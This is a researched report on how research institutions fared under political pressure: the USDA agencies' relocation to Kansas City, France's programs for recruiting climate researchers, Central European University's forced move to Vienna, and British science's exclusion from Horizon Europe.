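California tried to replace some of the federal measurements. In September 2018 Governor Jerry Brown announced that the state would launch "our own damn satellite" to find sources of greenhouse gases, working with the company Planet. This led to Carbon Mapper, a nonprofit that publicly launched in 2021 with about $100 million in philanthropic backing. Its first satellite went into orbit in August 2024, almost six years after Brown's announcement and more than three years after the Trump administration left office.

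Carbon Mapper can detect methane plumes from individual landfills and gas facilities, and it publishes its findings. It cannot order repairs, but regulators can use its data to demand them. The project was less independent of the federal government than Brown suggested, because NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory developed the instrument. California could build on decades of federal research because Congress had kept funding it.

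The $100 million behind Carbon Mapper was a large sum for a charity but only about a tenth of what Congress added each year to the administration's requests for the four research accounts. The money also had to last for years and paid for only one kind of measurement. The committees cost even less because their members already had jobs elsewhere.

### The move to Kansas City

Congress was much less successful at protecting research agencies when the administration moved them instead of cutting their budgets. In August 2018 the Department of Agriculture announced that it would move most of its Economic Research Service (ERS) out of Washington, along with most of the National Institute of Food and Agriculture (NIFA). ERS economists study subjects such as farm income, food prices and rural life, and NIFA awards research grants, mostly to universities.

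The department said the move would save money, help it recruit and bring staff closer to farmers. Critics suspected it was a way to shrink the agencies. KCUR's *These research agencies still haven't recovered after they were forced to move* (2021) presents the move as a fallback after Congress refused to cut the agencies. The acting White House chief of staff called the move "a wonderful way to streamline government".

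In June 2019 the department chose Kansas City, about a thousand miles away, and gave employees until the end of September to decide whether to move. About 75% of those affected declined and left, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Relocation of the USDA Research Agencies* (2020). The recovery figures below come mostly from GAO's *Agency Relocations* (2022).

| | Before the move | Low point | Afterward |
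|---|---|---|---|
| ERS permanent staff | 273 (September 2018) | 106 (February 2020) | 285 (June 2022) |
| NIFA permanent staff | 288 (September 2018) | 105 (February 2020) | 323 (June 2022) |
| ERS research reports | 37 (2018) | 11 (2020) | Near earlier levels in 2021 |
| Median time for NIFA to fund a competitive grant | 205 days (2018 proposals) | 235 days (2019 proposals) | Faster for 2020 proposals than in any of the previous five years |

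KSTP's *USDA relocations curtail ag research, farmer confidence* reports that articles by ERS staff in academic journals also fell, from 100 in 2018 to 64 in 2020. But the number of "outlook" reports, which forecast farm markets, held steady. ERS had a legal duty to publish these, so managers assigned the remaining staff to them and delayed other research. The disruption also affected university researchers, who were left waiting for money because NIFA had funded only 53% of its competitive grants for 2019 by the end of March 2020.

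ERS and NIFA had largely recovered within two years, measured by headcount and number of reports, whereas German university departments had still not recovered almost half a century after the Nazi dismissals. The two agencies could recruit freely under a new administration that wanted them to recover. It also helped that they stopped requiring everyone to move and let people work from home, which became normal during the pandemic. NIFA hired 71 people into permanently remote posts between August 2021 and May 2022.

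ERS and NIFA did not recover the experience they had lost. Before the move, 84% of ERS staff and 82% of NIFA staff had worked there for more than two years. By September 2021, those shares were 34% and 21%. The share of Black employees at NIFA fell from 47% to 19%. GAO counted reports and measured processing times but did not judge whether the new economists' work was as good as their predecessors', so two years is the shortest plausible estimate of the recovery time.

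The department had predicted savings of $300 million over 15 years. An association of agricultural economists calculated that the move would instead cost between $83 million and $182 million, counting lost research. Its members had an interest in the outcome, but they were right that many people would leave. GAO later found weaknesses in the department's analysis and concluded that Kansas City may not have been the best choice even for the department's own goals.

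In the statement accompanying the 2019 spending act, Congress had supported an "indefinite delay" of a related reorganization of ERS and asked for a proper analysis of costs and benefits. The same act increased NIFA's budget by 4.5%. The department moved the agencies anyway, and they kept their funding but lost most of their experienced staff. The department's inspector general found that it had the legal authority to move the agencies but had not complied with the 2018 spending act's approval and reporting requirements, which the department now considered unconstitutional.

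### What held from 2025

After Trump returned to office, his administration requested deeper cuts. For fiscal 2026, it asked Congress to cut the EPA by more than 54%, the Energy Department's office for renewable energy and efficiency by 74% and ARPA-E by 56% (AGU, 2025). It also proposed ending most programs in NOAA's research office. Congress moved some of those programs to the weather service and kept funding the rest, according to the American Institute of Physics. About a year into the term, a news story summarized in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Trump Tried To Gut Science Funding. Courts And Congress Have Rebuffed Him* concluded that Congress and lawsuits had prevented what scientists feared most.

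But this time the administration also challenged Congress's control over spending. E&E News' *How Trump's assault on science is blinding America to climate change* reports that the White House ordered NOAA, NASA and other agencies to freeze billions of dollars before Congress could act. In July 2025 the EPA announced that it would close its Office of Research and Development, its main scientific arm. Funding from Congress does little to protect research if the agency won't spend it or has dismissed the scientists it was meant to pay.

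The Department of Agriculture lost 21% of its workforce in 2025, according to *Under Trump, the Department of Agriculture Has Ditched Conservation and Climate Efforts* (Gustin and Aldhous, 2026). The department then began a far larger version of the Kansas City move. *US farm agency staff warn trade, research, aid programs at risk* (Douglas, 2026) reports that it planned to send more than half of its 4,600 Washington-area employees to regional offices, and that many were refusing to go. The plan includes closing the Beltsville Agricultural Research Center in Maryland, whose scientists were looking for new jobs or preparing to move in September 2026, according to *This USDA lab has studied threats to food and farms for decades* (Byars, 2026). Beltsville may recover more slowly than ERS did because field experiments can't be moved the way economists' data can.

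USDA could learn from its experience in 2019, and it had generally agreed with GAO's recommendations for handling relocations. Yet Heckman and Newhouse (2026) report in *USDA hasn't looked at staff attrition ahead of relocations* that it had not studied how many people would leave this time. In *Department of Agriculture* (November 2026), GAO found little transparency about whether USDA had analyzed key issues before deciding.

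The National Climate Assessment, which had survived Trump's first term, fared worst. In April 2025 the administration dismissed all of the nearly 400 scientists and other experts writing the sixth edition, most of them volunteers. The 1990 law was still in force, but it had worked in the first term because officials were willing to carry it out. It gave the authors no right to continue, and because the next edition was not due until 2028, the administration could stop the work years before missing a deadline.

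Within days, AGU and the American Meteorological Society, which had helped pay for the revived advisory committee in 2018, invited researchers to submit the work to a joint collection spanning more than two dozen journals. This gave the authors a place to publish with peer review that the government did not control. The societies said from the start that the collection would not replace the assessment. The assessment's authors must weigh all the evidence about a region or industry and agree on what it means, and federal agencies and the public then review their draft. A journal collection contains only the papers researchers choose to submit, so a city engineer sizing a storm drain would have to find the relevant ones and reconcile them alone.

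## France's Make Our Planet Great Again grants and what became of the recipients

On June 1, 2017, hours after Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, President Emmanuel Macron invited American climate researchers to continue their work in France. His offer was to relocate the researchers, whereas the American substitutes kept particular tasks going at home. Macron named the program Make Our Planet Great Again, a play on Trump's campaign slogan, and his government opened a website for applicants a week later.

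### What the grants offered

The French Ministry of Higher Education and Research originally planned to spend €60 million on about 50 researchers over five years, with the state paying half and the host institutions the rest (*Make Our Planet Great Again*, 2017). Scientists living anywhere outside France could apply if they had worked with a French laboratory to prepare a project on climate change, the Earth system or the shift away from fossil fuels.

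The grants ran for three to five years. According to The Local's *Macron offsets Trump by opening arms to US climate change scientists* (2017), senior researchers got €1.5 million, which paid for two assistants and two doctoral students. Junior researchers, those no more than 12 years past their doctorate, got up to €1 million to cover their salary, two students and expenses. Spouses received French work permits.

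A senior grant cost about 16 times as much as a two-year fellowship from Germany's Philipp Schwartz Initiative, mainly because it paid for a whole working group. The French program was also closer to ordinary recruitment than to a rescue, although a political shock had made recruiting easier. The jury judged the quality of applicants' science and what they would add to the host laboratory, and winners did not have to be in danger.

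Germany joined in July 2017 with €15 million of its own and received 287 applications from 40 countries, as Mongabay's *Should I stay or should I go?* (2017) reports. It funded 13 projects between May 2018 and December 2022, with budgets of up to €1 million or €1.5 million each, according to DAAD's *Franco-German Fellowship Programme on Climate, Energy, and Earth System Research*.

### From 5,000 inquiries to 43 awards

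More than 5,000 people expressed interest in the French program, and 1,822 completed an application, including 1,123 who lived in the United States. These totals, which the French Ministry of Higher Education and Research published in December 2017, cover everything from doctoral study to short visits. Far fewer people applied for the large grants. Mongabay counted 255 submissions, 55% of them (about 140) from scientists working in the United States. The government later put the number of submissions at nearly 350 in a written answer to the National Assembly, *Candidature des chercheurs étrangers dans le domaine climatique*. CNRS, the national research center, picked about 80 of them to go before an international jury.

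| Round | Winners | Based in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | 18 | 13 |
| 2018 | 14 | 6 |
| 2019 | 11 | 3 |
| Total | 43 | 22 |

Most of these figures come from *Shaping Transatlantic Climate Research Collaboration*, an October 2022 booklet from the Embassy of France in the United States. Its text gives five US-based winners for 2018 and 21 overall, but its list of researchers includes six from the 2018 round. In March 2019, the French Ministry of Higher Education and Research announced 12 winners in the third round and a total of 42, although adding 12 to the 32 earlier winners gives 44. Withdrawals may explain some of these discrepancies, since at least one winner turned the money down.

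Interest from the United States faded quickly. Americans and others working there took 72% of the awards in the first round but only 27% in the third. The second round mostly gave another chance to people who had missed out in the first. Of its 38 candidates, 34 had already submitted a project, according to the jury's report, ANR's *Compte-rendu des travaux du comité scientifique* (2018). By then it was also becoming clear that Congress would reject most of Trump's proposed cuts.

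### Why they came

Few of the winners who explained their decision said they had been driven out. Ashley Ballantyne, a climate scientist at the University of Montana, told Mongabay that the opportunity had attracted him to France. He had struggled to keep his research funded in the United States, but he attributed this to competition rather than a deliberate effort to cut his funding. In Scientific American's *French Program That Lampoons Trump's Catchphrase Draws U.S. Scientists*, James Clark, an ecologist at Duke University, complained of colleagues with almost no research budgets and called this "a trend that's been going on for decades".

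Politics mattered more to some of the Europeans. For *What now for scientists who fled U.S. because of Trump?*, Harvey (2020) interviewed three winners. Philip Schulz, a German who studied solar cells at a federal laboratory in Colorado, was finishing a temporary post and considering jobs on both sides of the Atlantic. Trump's election raised "quite some concerns about the priorities of this administration" and helped him decide. Thomas Lauvaux, a Frenchman who had spent ten years in the United States, said grant proposals with climate keywords were "very likely to get chopped". He found much more political support for his work on urban emissions when he went home.

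The third was Camille Parmesan, an American ecologist who had moved to the University of Plymouth in England before the 2016 election. Brexit made her want to leave, and Trump's victory put her off returning to the United States. Offord reports in *France Announces Winners of "Make Our Planet Great Again" Grants* that she told the Associated Press Macron's offer gave her "such a psychological boost". The official list places her at the University of Texas, where she still had an affiliation, so the 13 first-round winners counted as US-based include at least one who was already working in Europe.

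France welcomed returning Europeans from the start. CNRS News describes the offer as an invitation to come "(or return)" to France. In April 2025 the campaign group Stand Up For Science claimed that most of the 43 winners were French. The official lists give the winners' previous employers but not their nationalities, so the claim can't be checked against them. If it is true, much of the program's success came from bringing back people who had left France.

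### The first 13 American winners

Not everyone awarded a grant moved to France. In January 2018 a federal laboratory in Boulder, Colorado, congratulated two of its scientists, Barbara Ervens and Joost de Gouw, and called their coming departures "a significant loss to the Boulder community" (NOAA's *Make Our Planet Great Again selections* (2018)). De Gouw declined the grant, according to his university page (University of Colorado Boulder's *Joost de Gouw*), and became a professor at the university the same year.

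Two of the 13 clearly stayed in France. By December 2020, both Parmesan and Schulz had permanent posts at CNRS, and Parmesan expected to stay until she retired. She now directs a CNRS ecology station in the Pyrenees, according to the Aspen Global Change Institute's *Camille Parmesan* and the staff list of the station, SETE. Institutional pages and interviews therefore show what became of three of the 13.

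| Outcome | Number | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Never came | 1 | de Gouw |
| Stayed in a permanent French post | 2 | Parmesan, Schulz |
| Returned to the United States | None established | |
| Moved on to another country | None established | |
| In the program's October 2022 booklet, later career untraced | 9 | Balaji, Boucharel, Cantrell, Derry, Ervens, Giannini, Lauvaux, Renard, Teixidó |
| Absent from the booklet and untraced | 1 | Sanderson |

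The nine recipients in the booklet should not count as retained, because the grants, awarded in December 2017 for up to five years, were only just running out in October 2022. The ambassador writes in the foreword that the first phase is drawing to a close. Two years earlier, Lauvaux had told Harvey that he was considering long-term posts in France but might go back if Joe Biden's administration created opportunities. At most 12 of the 13 took up their grants, so the retention rate is at least two in 12, but the evidence does not set a useful upper limit.

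Neither of the two who stayed had given up an established job in the United States. Schulz's post was ending and Parmesan had already left. Such people are probably the easiest to keep, because a tenured American professor with a house and a laboratory has something to go back to. Some winners kept working in both countries. Clark's project, which grew to more than 100 collaborators studying how forests reproduce, was led jointly from Duke and Grenoble. In Germany, Helmuth Thomas, an ocean chemist, became head of a new institute for carbon cycles in 2021 and a professor a year later, but this is one career out of 13 projects.

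Ramachandran Subramanian, who came from Carnegie Mellon University, used his grant to set up a network of air pollution sensors in African cities that had no reference monitors. Christopher Cantrell, who came from Colorado, used his to measure how pollution from Paris reacts with air from nearby forests, using aircraft, balloons and a tower. A large field experiment like this can easily use up a five-year grant before anyone knows the results. Cantrell's team finished the measurements only in July 2022, more than four years after he won the grant, and still had to analyze them.

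### How much research moved

Macron told the first winners that "We will be there to replace" American financing of climate research, according to Daily Sabah's *France names winners of climate research grants including 13 lucky US-based scientists* (2017). The planned €60 million was far too little to do that. It came to €12 million a year, less than 2% of what Congress was adding to the White House's requests for environmental and climate research.

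The number of recipients was also small compared with the American workforce. Over three rounds, 22 US-based researchers won French grants, fewer than a tenth of the number of scientists who left the EPA alone in Trump's first 18 months.

Most American climate scientists never seriously considered going. Those who spoke to Mongabay in late 2017 had families, were waiting to see what Congress would do, or thought they should stay and argue. Matthew Shupe of the University of Colorado, whose funding came almost entirely from programs Trump wanted to cut, said he would try presenting his research as weather prediction before he thought of leaving. A chief scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists said she knew of very few people who had left. She saw more scientists moving from federal agencies to companies and charities, which took their expertise out of government but kept it in the country.

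The global gain was probably smaller still, because many of the winners would have continued their climate research in the United States, where funding mostly survived. For these researchers, France added only the value of better funding and new collaborators.

### Objections in France

French scientists complained that the government was courting foreigners while neglecting the researchers it already had. Olivier Berné, an astrophysicist at CNRS, said the money had already been set aside for future research and might have been better spent on universities. "For us, this is difficult to swallow," he added, as quoted in *Macron's call for foreign climate researchers gets Gallic shrug* (Pells, 2017). The ministry had described its €30 million as additional funding. Both descriptions could be accurate because the money came from an existing national investment fund, so it was extra for the laboratories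 that won it but not necessarily for French research as a whole. The hosts provided the other half of the funding, which they could not spend on other researchers.

In September 2017 Damien Adam, a member of parliament from Macron's party, asked the government to reassure worried researchers. The government replied in May 2019, citing a special allocation of €25 million for French laboratories and a larger research budget in 2018. The allocation nearly matched the state's share of the grants, but the government did not address Berné's complaint about where the €30 million had come from, or the shortage of permanent jobs.

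The grants were temporary, so anyone who wanted to stay needed a permanent post. After the second round, the jury asked the organizers to clarify how the eligibility rules treated such posts. Parmesan and Schulz each got one at CNRS, which was the best possible result for the program. But if the number of CNRS posts was fixed, two other candidates missed out. American mathematicians faced the same competition for jobs, on a far larger scale, when Soviet émigrés arrived in the 1990s.

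### The fellowships that kept the name

France still awards fellowships called Make Our Planet Great Again, but they are a different program. According to Campus France's *125 new MOPGA 2025 laureates are coming to France* (2025), the foreign ministry awarded 125 in 2025 to early-career researchers from 42 countries, each for a 12-month stay. Adding these to the original 43 would wrongly suggest that France kept awarding the large grants after 2019. A one-year visit can start a collaboration, but it does not pay for a team or give much time to look for a permanent post.

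### Choose France for Science

In 2019 the program's scientific coordinator, Stéphane Blanc, predicted a "snowball effect" that would lead to other programs. After Trump returned to office and began cutting research, Macron launched a successor, Choose France for Science, on May 5, 2025. It is open to all disciplines. According to the French Ministry of Higher Education and Research's *The Choose France for Science initiative* (2026), the host can offer either a permanent post or a fixed-term contract. The grant covers the first two to three years, and the researcher promises to apply for a competitive European or international grant within that time.

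| | Make Our Planet Great Again | Choose France for Science |
|---|---|---|
| Planned budget | €60 million, including the hosts' half | €100 million |
| Most a researcher could get | €1.5 million | €5 million |
| Most the state would pay of that | €750,000 | €2.5 million |
| Length | 3 to 5 years | 2 to 3 years |
| Winners | 43 in three rounds | 46 by January 2026 |
| Winners based in the United States | 22 (51%) | 41 (89%) |

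The French Ministry of Higher Education and Research's *Profile of the first 46 recipients* (2026) shows that the jury accepted 46 of 119 applications. That 39% success rate makes the process look less selective than it was, because people had started more than 2,000 applications and most never reached the jury.

In 2017 US researchers were reacting mostly to budget proposals, whereas in 2025 many had lost funding or jobs. Eight of the 46 came from Columbia University, more than from any other institution. The government had frozen $400 million of Columbia's federal grants, and the university had laid off almost 180 employees before it reached a settlement, according to The PIE News.

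French critics repeated their old objections. Stand Up For Science France's *Accueillir les scientifiques en exil. Garantir la liberté académique* (2025) criticized the first announcement for offering fixed-term contracts in a few priority fields and making hosts pay at least half, when many were already short of money. The final rules partly addressed this by allowing permanent posts and covering every discipline, and one winner went to an institute of languages, but hosts still had to share the cost. The group also said that the government had cut €3.1 billion from higher education and research that year, and had cut the budget of PAUSE, its program for scholars in exile, by 60%. If so, France was spending more to attract eminent researchers from American universities while spending less on people who had fled for their safety. Unions called the new scheme "unacceptable", according to Times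 Higher Education's *Invest in French research before courting US scholars, unions say* (2025).

Arrivals are harder to count than awards, as they were in 2018. *Choose France for Science* (2026), a February brochure from the French Ministry of Higher Education and Research, states that nearly 50 scientists "have already joined the programme", which need not mean that they had moved. Some had, including the mathematician Zhongkai Tao, who left Berkeley for an institute near Paris, according to Briefly's *Dozens of researchers will move to France from US*. The astrophysicist Kartik Sheth, formerly of NASA, was due to take a three-year position at Aix-Marseille University. Aix-Marseille had also welcomed eight US-based academics through its own program, which drew nearly 300 applicants (The Daily Climate's *Scientists leave U.S. over Trump-era policies and find new footing in France*). Some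 of these people may also be among the 46, since Aix-Marseille is one of the national program's main hosts, so the two groups can't be added together. Retention can't be judged until the first grants end, in about 2028.

The European Union began its own effort, Choose Europe, on the same day as France's, with €500 million for 2025 to 2027. By early 2026 the European Commission counted 101 European programs for attracting researchers, and applications to the European Research Council from scientists in the United States had more than doubled in a year. These figures come from Newser, which also quotes *Nature*'s assessment that a few dozen departures would barely affect American universities, which have more than 1.5 million faculty members. The applications are a better sign of how many people would consider leaving than of how many will leave, because most applicants for such grants do not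 win one, and some who do will use the offer to get a better job at home, as de Gouw may have done.

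## Central European University's move from Budapest to Vienna

Two months before Macron invited American climate researchers to France, Hungary's parliament passed a law that eventually drove out Central European University (CEU), which taught social sciences and humanities to graduate students in Budapest. When the government stopped CEU from awarding American degrees there, the university moved the degree programs and the people who taught them to Vienna, so its academics did not have to apply for rescue grants one by one.

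### Two universities in one

George Soros, who also paid for the International Science Foundation, founded CEU in 1991. It held its first classes in Prague and moved to Budapest in 1993 after a conflict between Soros and the Czech government. Legally it was two universities that shared buildings and teachers. One was American, chartered by New York State and accredited by an American agency, although it had no campus in the United States. The other was Hungarian, with Hungarian accreditation and the same name in Hungarian, Közép-európai Egyetem (KEE). According to Science|Business, 80% of CEU's courses led to American degrees.

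CEU's New York charter gave it the right to award degrees, but it needed Hungary's permission to teach degree programs in Budapest. On April 4, 2017, Hungary added conditions for that permission, even for universities it had already approved. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-66/18 Commission v Hungary* (2020) describes two of them. A university from outside Europe's common market needed a treaty between Hungary and its home country, and every foreign university also had to teach in its home country.

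The law also barred a foreign university and its Hungarian partner from using the same name in different languages. Of the 24 foreign universities in Hungary, CEU seemed to be the only one this rule would seriously affect, according to *Hungary*, the Council of Europe's summary of an opinion by its legal advisers.

The government said the law would protect the quality of teaching. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán also complained that CEU had an unfair advantage because it issued American degrees without operating in America. CEU responded by setting up programs with Bard College, its partner in New York State. But it could do nothing more to meet the treaty condition, which required the Hungarian government's signature. The Daily Herald's *Soros-backed university in Hungary partly moving to Vienna* reports that officials indicated they would not sign the agreement with New York.

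In October 2018, CEU announced that its trustees had authorized a move as of December 1 (CEU, 2018). The government still did not sign. On December 3, 20 months after the law passed, rector Michael Ignatieff confirmed the move and said "CEU has been forced out" (Daily News Hungary, *Decision has been made*).

### The move and who paid for it

CEU needed approval from its American accreditor for the new site and permission from Austria to teach there. Index (2018) reported that Austrian officials had already registered the American programs by the time of the December announcement. Austria later accredited CEU as a private university, so CEU again has two legal identities, one American and one Austrian.

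Students who had already enrolled could finish in Budapest, so CEU spent a year operating in both cities. AFP's *University targeted in Hungary opens in Vienna* (2019) reports that the Vienna site opened to 600 students, and that many students and professors were commuting the 240 kilometers between the two capitals. *Soros gives CEU €750 million as Vienna move completed* (McKie, 2019) reports that all students on American degrees were to be in Vienna from September 2020.

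Ignatieff put the cost of leaving Budapest at €200 million between 2019 and 2025. That would have paid for about 2,100 two-year fellowships from Germany's Philipp Schwartz Initiative, more than three times as many researchers as the initiative supported in its first decade. The comparison is a little unfair to CEU, because the move also preserved courses, doctoral training and working groups, which individual fellowships generally do not, and because the €200 million probably includes some of the ordinary cost of running a university in a more expensive city.

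Soros paid for the move. When the Vienna campus opened in November 2019, he promised CEU €750 million, according to McKie and the Associated Press (2019). Research Professional News' *Funding boosted as Hungarian government forces university to move* puts the new money at €550 million. Either amount was more than twice the estimated cost of the move, but the money was also meant to support CEU's work for years afterward and to fund a new international network of universities.

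### Whether another university could have done it

CEU's existing endowment made the move easier, but new money was probably essential. The move cost about €33 million a year. A university that spends 4% of its endowment each year would need more than €800 million to cover that alone. CEU is rich by European standards, but its endowment has recently been only about €554 million. It could afford to move because its founder was alive, very wealthy and personally involved in the dispute.

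The American charter was just as important. A university usually cannot take its right to award degrees to another country, but New York had granted most of CEU's, and Hungary could not cancel what New York had granted. CEU could therefore offer students in Vienna the same American degree they would have received in Budapest. By contrast, the 15 private universities that Turkey closed in 2016 had received their right to award degrees from Turkey itself.

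CEU also had somewhere to go. The PIE News reported its trustees' chairman as saying that Vienna and the Austrian government had welcomed it "with open arms", and a Czech minister had offered buildings in Prague. Vienna was close enough for people to commute while they decided whether to move their families. CEU taught in English, drew most of its students from abroad and had no large laboratories. It had more than two years between the law and the first classes in Vienna, and the Hungarian government had not seized its money or buildings.

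A university with no rich donor might have managed a smaller move, perhaps by transferring a few programs to a foreign partner. A university without a foreign charter would have needed new authority to award degrees before it could promise them to students, who might not have waited. A technical university with CEU's money and charter would have had much more to rebuild.

### The institutes that stayed under state control

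The Hungarian Academy of Sciences had no comparable option of moving abroad. In June 2019 it warned that the government's planned takeover of its research institutes threatened academic freedom, AFP reported. The state took them over that year. In an October 2018 letter, Ignatieff had described the state's overhaul of research institutes as part of the crackdown surrounding CEU's decision to leave.

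The academy's institutes were public bodies that depended on Hungarian law and state funding. A foreign university could have hired some of their researchers, but even with a donor as rich as Soros, it could not have moved an institute without the consent of the government that was taking it over.

A takeover of this kind changes who controls the budget and appointments but leaves the researchers, laboratories and salaries in place. Paper counts may fall little for years, because researchers can continue work they have already started. Much of the harm could come from projects that nobody proposes because a politically appointed manager might object, and those leave no record. Hungary's loss of CEU was easier to see, because an entire teaching program left the country.

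### What moved and what stayed

CEU's job advertisement *Program Manager (f/m/d)* lists what remains in Budapest: a democracy institute, an institute for advanced study, a summer university, and the Blinken Open Society Archives, which hold about 7.5 kilometers of shelved material on the Cold War and human rights. A library also stayed. The staff figures for 2026 come from Német (2026), *A CEU nyitott a budapesti visszatérésre, de nem költözne vissza teljesen Bécsből*.

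| | 2019, around the time of the move | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Students | About 1,200 | More than 1,400 |
| Staff | About 700 | 788: 476 in Vienna and 312 in Budapest |
| Degree teaching | Mostly in Budapest | All in Vienna |
| Archives | Budapest | Budapest |

CEU did not shrink. It has about as many graduate students as before the move, plus about 250 undergraduates, whom it did not teach in Budapest. Two-fifths of the staff still work in Budapest, mainly in administration. This kept some local jobs and meant that CEU did not have to replace its experienced administrators all at once. The totals do not show how many of the 476 staff in Vienna moved from Budapest, or how many others left CEU because they could not move.

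Hungarian students lost more than those figures suggest. In 2019 about 255 of CEU's 1,217 students, or 21%, were not international. Német reports that Americans are now the largest national group on its master's courses, at 10%. If that ranking includes Hungarians, they make up at most 10% of master's students, so their share has probably at least halved. The comparison is not quite exact, because the 2019 figure also includes doctoral students.

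Hungarians who want a CEU degree now have to live in Vienna, which is more expensive than Budapest, or travel there. *CEU to maintain its presence in Budapest* (CEU Alumni Petitioner, 2024) says students from poorer backgrounds find it increasingly difficult to study in Vienna. The petitioners were campaigning to keep the Budapest campus, but their claim is plausible. Research visits, public lectures and an archive in Budapest are useful to people who already have an academic career, but they do not replace a degree course for a 22-year-old.

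### The judgment of October 2020

The European Commission, which enforces EU law, took Hungary to the Court of Justice in 2018. National governments control most education policy, so much of the case relied on trade law. Hungary had promised under a World Trade Organization agreement to treat foreign providers of higher education no worse than its own. The EU is also a party to that agreement, so the agreement is part of EU law and the court could enforce it.

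The court ruled on October 6, 2020, that both conditions it examined were illegal. The treaty requirement put foreign universities at a disadvantage because Hungary could decide whether they met it. The government argued that it needed the rule to protect public order and prevent fraud, but the court found that it had not shown a serious threat to public order, and that requiring a treaty that depended on the government's political wishes was an arbitrary way to prevent fraud. The court also rejected the requirement that foreign universities teach in their home country, since teaching there is no evidence of the quality of courses in Hungary.

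Both conditions also violated academic freedom under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The court held that this freedom protects universities as well as individual scholars, because a university needs its own infrastructure for research and teaching. The court recognized that CEU's academics could have remained free to speak and publish but still lost the institution that made their work possible.

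The judgment came three and a half years after the law and about a month after CEU was due to have all students in its American degree programs in Vienna. CEU could not wait for the courts because a university admits students every year and has to promise them a degree several years ahead. The judgment required Hungary to change its law, and the Commission could have sought fines if Hungary refused, but this procedure did not compensate CEU or restore its old position.

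CEU's leaders chose to remain in Vienna even after Hungary amended the law, according to *CEU Board of Trustees meeting to begin soon*, another update from the alumni campaign. By then they had paid for much of the move and had little reason to trust the Hungarian government. The case might have helped CEU more if the court had suspended the law while it decided. The judgment is more useful to future foreign universities in the EU than it was to CEU.

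### A campus that CEU never built

Soros's support for CEU had limits. CEU meant its first Vienna building to be temporary and planned to move to the Otto Wagner hospital site by 2023, according to Vindobona's *Soros University Leaves Budapest in Favor of Vienna* (2018). Diplomacy & Trade reported that the trustees endorsed the site unanimously, but CEU did not move there. It later planned a new campus on Vienna's Eichenstrasse. According to the alumni petitioners, it emerged in June 2024 that Soros's Open Society Foundations would not pay for the construction, and CEU abandoned the plan that November. CEU kept a permanent campus as a long-term aim.

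The same shortage of money threatened CEU's Budapest site. *CEU is going ahead with "sunsetting" and "uncoupling"*, also by the alumni campaigners, says that in May 2024 a senior manager called selling some of the Budapest buildings a legitimate option. CEU had separated the finances of the two sites, and the campaigners inferred that the foundations were paying all of Budapest's costs. By November the leadership had decided to keep Budapest in its strategy. CEU no longer depended on Hungary's government, but it still depended heavily on one donor, whose priorities could also change.

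### After Hungary's 2026 election

Orbán lost the election of April 12, 2026, to Péter Magyar's Tisza party. The next day CEU's rector, Carsten Schneider, said degree teaching would stay in Vienna. "You cannot move a university twice," he said in Times Higher Education's *University exiled by Orbán to remain abroad after election defeat* (2026). CEU had already moved twice if the move from Prague counts, but it had only about 100 students when it started in Prague. Schneider also said that Orbán might win again in two years, which would put CEU at the same risk if it had fully returned.

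The election did make it easier for CEU to expand in Budapest. In 2024 CEU had asked Hungary to recognize its Budapest unit as a research site, which would help it bring in researchers from outside Europe on long-term visas. Hungary agreed on April 28, 2026, just over two weeks after the election, according to Népszava's *Mégis visszatérhet Budapestre a CEU* (2026). In June the director of the archives said CEU would award degrees in both cities, possibly from that autumn. CEU's democracy institute denied this the next day, according to Nagy's *Megkérdeztük a CEU-t, egyelőre nincs tervben, hogy az egyetem visszatérjen Budapestre* (2026).

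By November Schneider was open to more teaching in Budapest, provided that it did not lower quality or force students to commute. Német reports that he told an interviewer CEU would need the government's goodwill and funding from other sources. Formal talks had not begun. The Vienna campus was also doing well, partly because of another political shock, Trump's return to office, since which applications from Americans had risen noticeably.

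CEU then began asking staff and students in both cities how it should develop the two sites. As of December 3, 2026, it had not decided whether to restart degree courses in Budapest, according to *Visszatérésre készülhet a CEU, már zajlanak a belső egyeztetések* (Molnár, 2026).

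## British science outside Horizon Europe and the cost of return

British researchers suffered a milder shock between 2021 and 2023 than CEU, which had to leave Hungary to continue teaching its American degrees. The researchers kept their posts, laboratories and national grants, but lost full access to Horizon Europe, the European Union's research program. Their government promised to replace the money, so most of what they lost was harder to value in money, such as the chance to lead a large project.

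### What association provides

Horizon Europe runs from 2021 to 2027, with €95.5 billion from the EU budget. Its first pillar mainly funds individuals. The European Research Council (ERC) funds researchers in any field based on their own proposals, with €1.5 million over five years for those starting out and up to €2.5 million for senior ones. The Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions (MSCA) pay for researchers to train or work in another country. The second pillar, worth about €54 billion, funds consortia of universities and companies from several countries working on a subject such as health or energy. One member, the coordinator, leads the project and deals with the EU. The third and smallest pillar supports new technologies and companies.

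A country outside the EU can join Horizon Europe by association, a treaty under which it pays into the program and its researchers compete on nearly equal terms with those in the EU. Researchers from countries without association can join many consortia, but they usually have to bring their own money and can't lead.

Britain and the EU agreed in principle in December 2020 that Britain would associate with Horizon Europe. According to Science|Business, the European Commission then blocked this because of wider disputes about relations after Brexit. The main dispute was over Northern Ireland, where Britain wanted to change trade rules it had accepted when it left the EU. The two sides settled that dispute in February 2023 and announced a deal on association that September, more than two and a half years after the program began.

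### How the guarantee worked

In November 2021 the British government introduced guarantee funding, which is national money promised to researchers who win an international grant they can't receive. The exclusion had begun ten months earlier, so the guarantee was a response to it rather than a precaution. The national funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), ran the scheme, and its *Apply for Horizon Europe guarantee funding* sets out the procedure.

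A researcher in Britain first applied to the European Commission in the usual way, with a proposal that included a British institution and a budget. European reviewers judged it against all the others. If it won, the Commission could not pay the British share. Researchers who won individual grants then had to show UKRI that the Commission had withdrawn its offer or that they had stopped preparing to sign the grant agreement. In a consortium, the coordinator and the Commission signed the grant agreement first, and the British team took part without EU money. UKRI then paid the team in installments over the life of the project.

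Reviewers across Europe went on assessing British proposals at no extra charge, so Britain did not have to build its own system of international review. But the guarantee therefore worked only as long as the EU let British applicants compete. This became a problem after Britain had associated, when a medical research partnership offered grants on four topics using EU money from earlier years. British organizations could not apply for that money, so they had no winning bids for UKRI to fund, and UKRI told them it could see no other solution.

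By September 2024 UKRI had committed more than £2 billion to over 4,000 grants, according to its *UK celebrates £2 billion milestone in Horizon Europe guarantee funding*. That is about £500,000 per grant. The final total will be higher, because UKRI kept accepting claims until at least November 2025.

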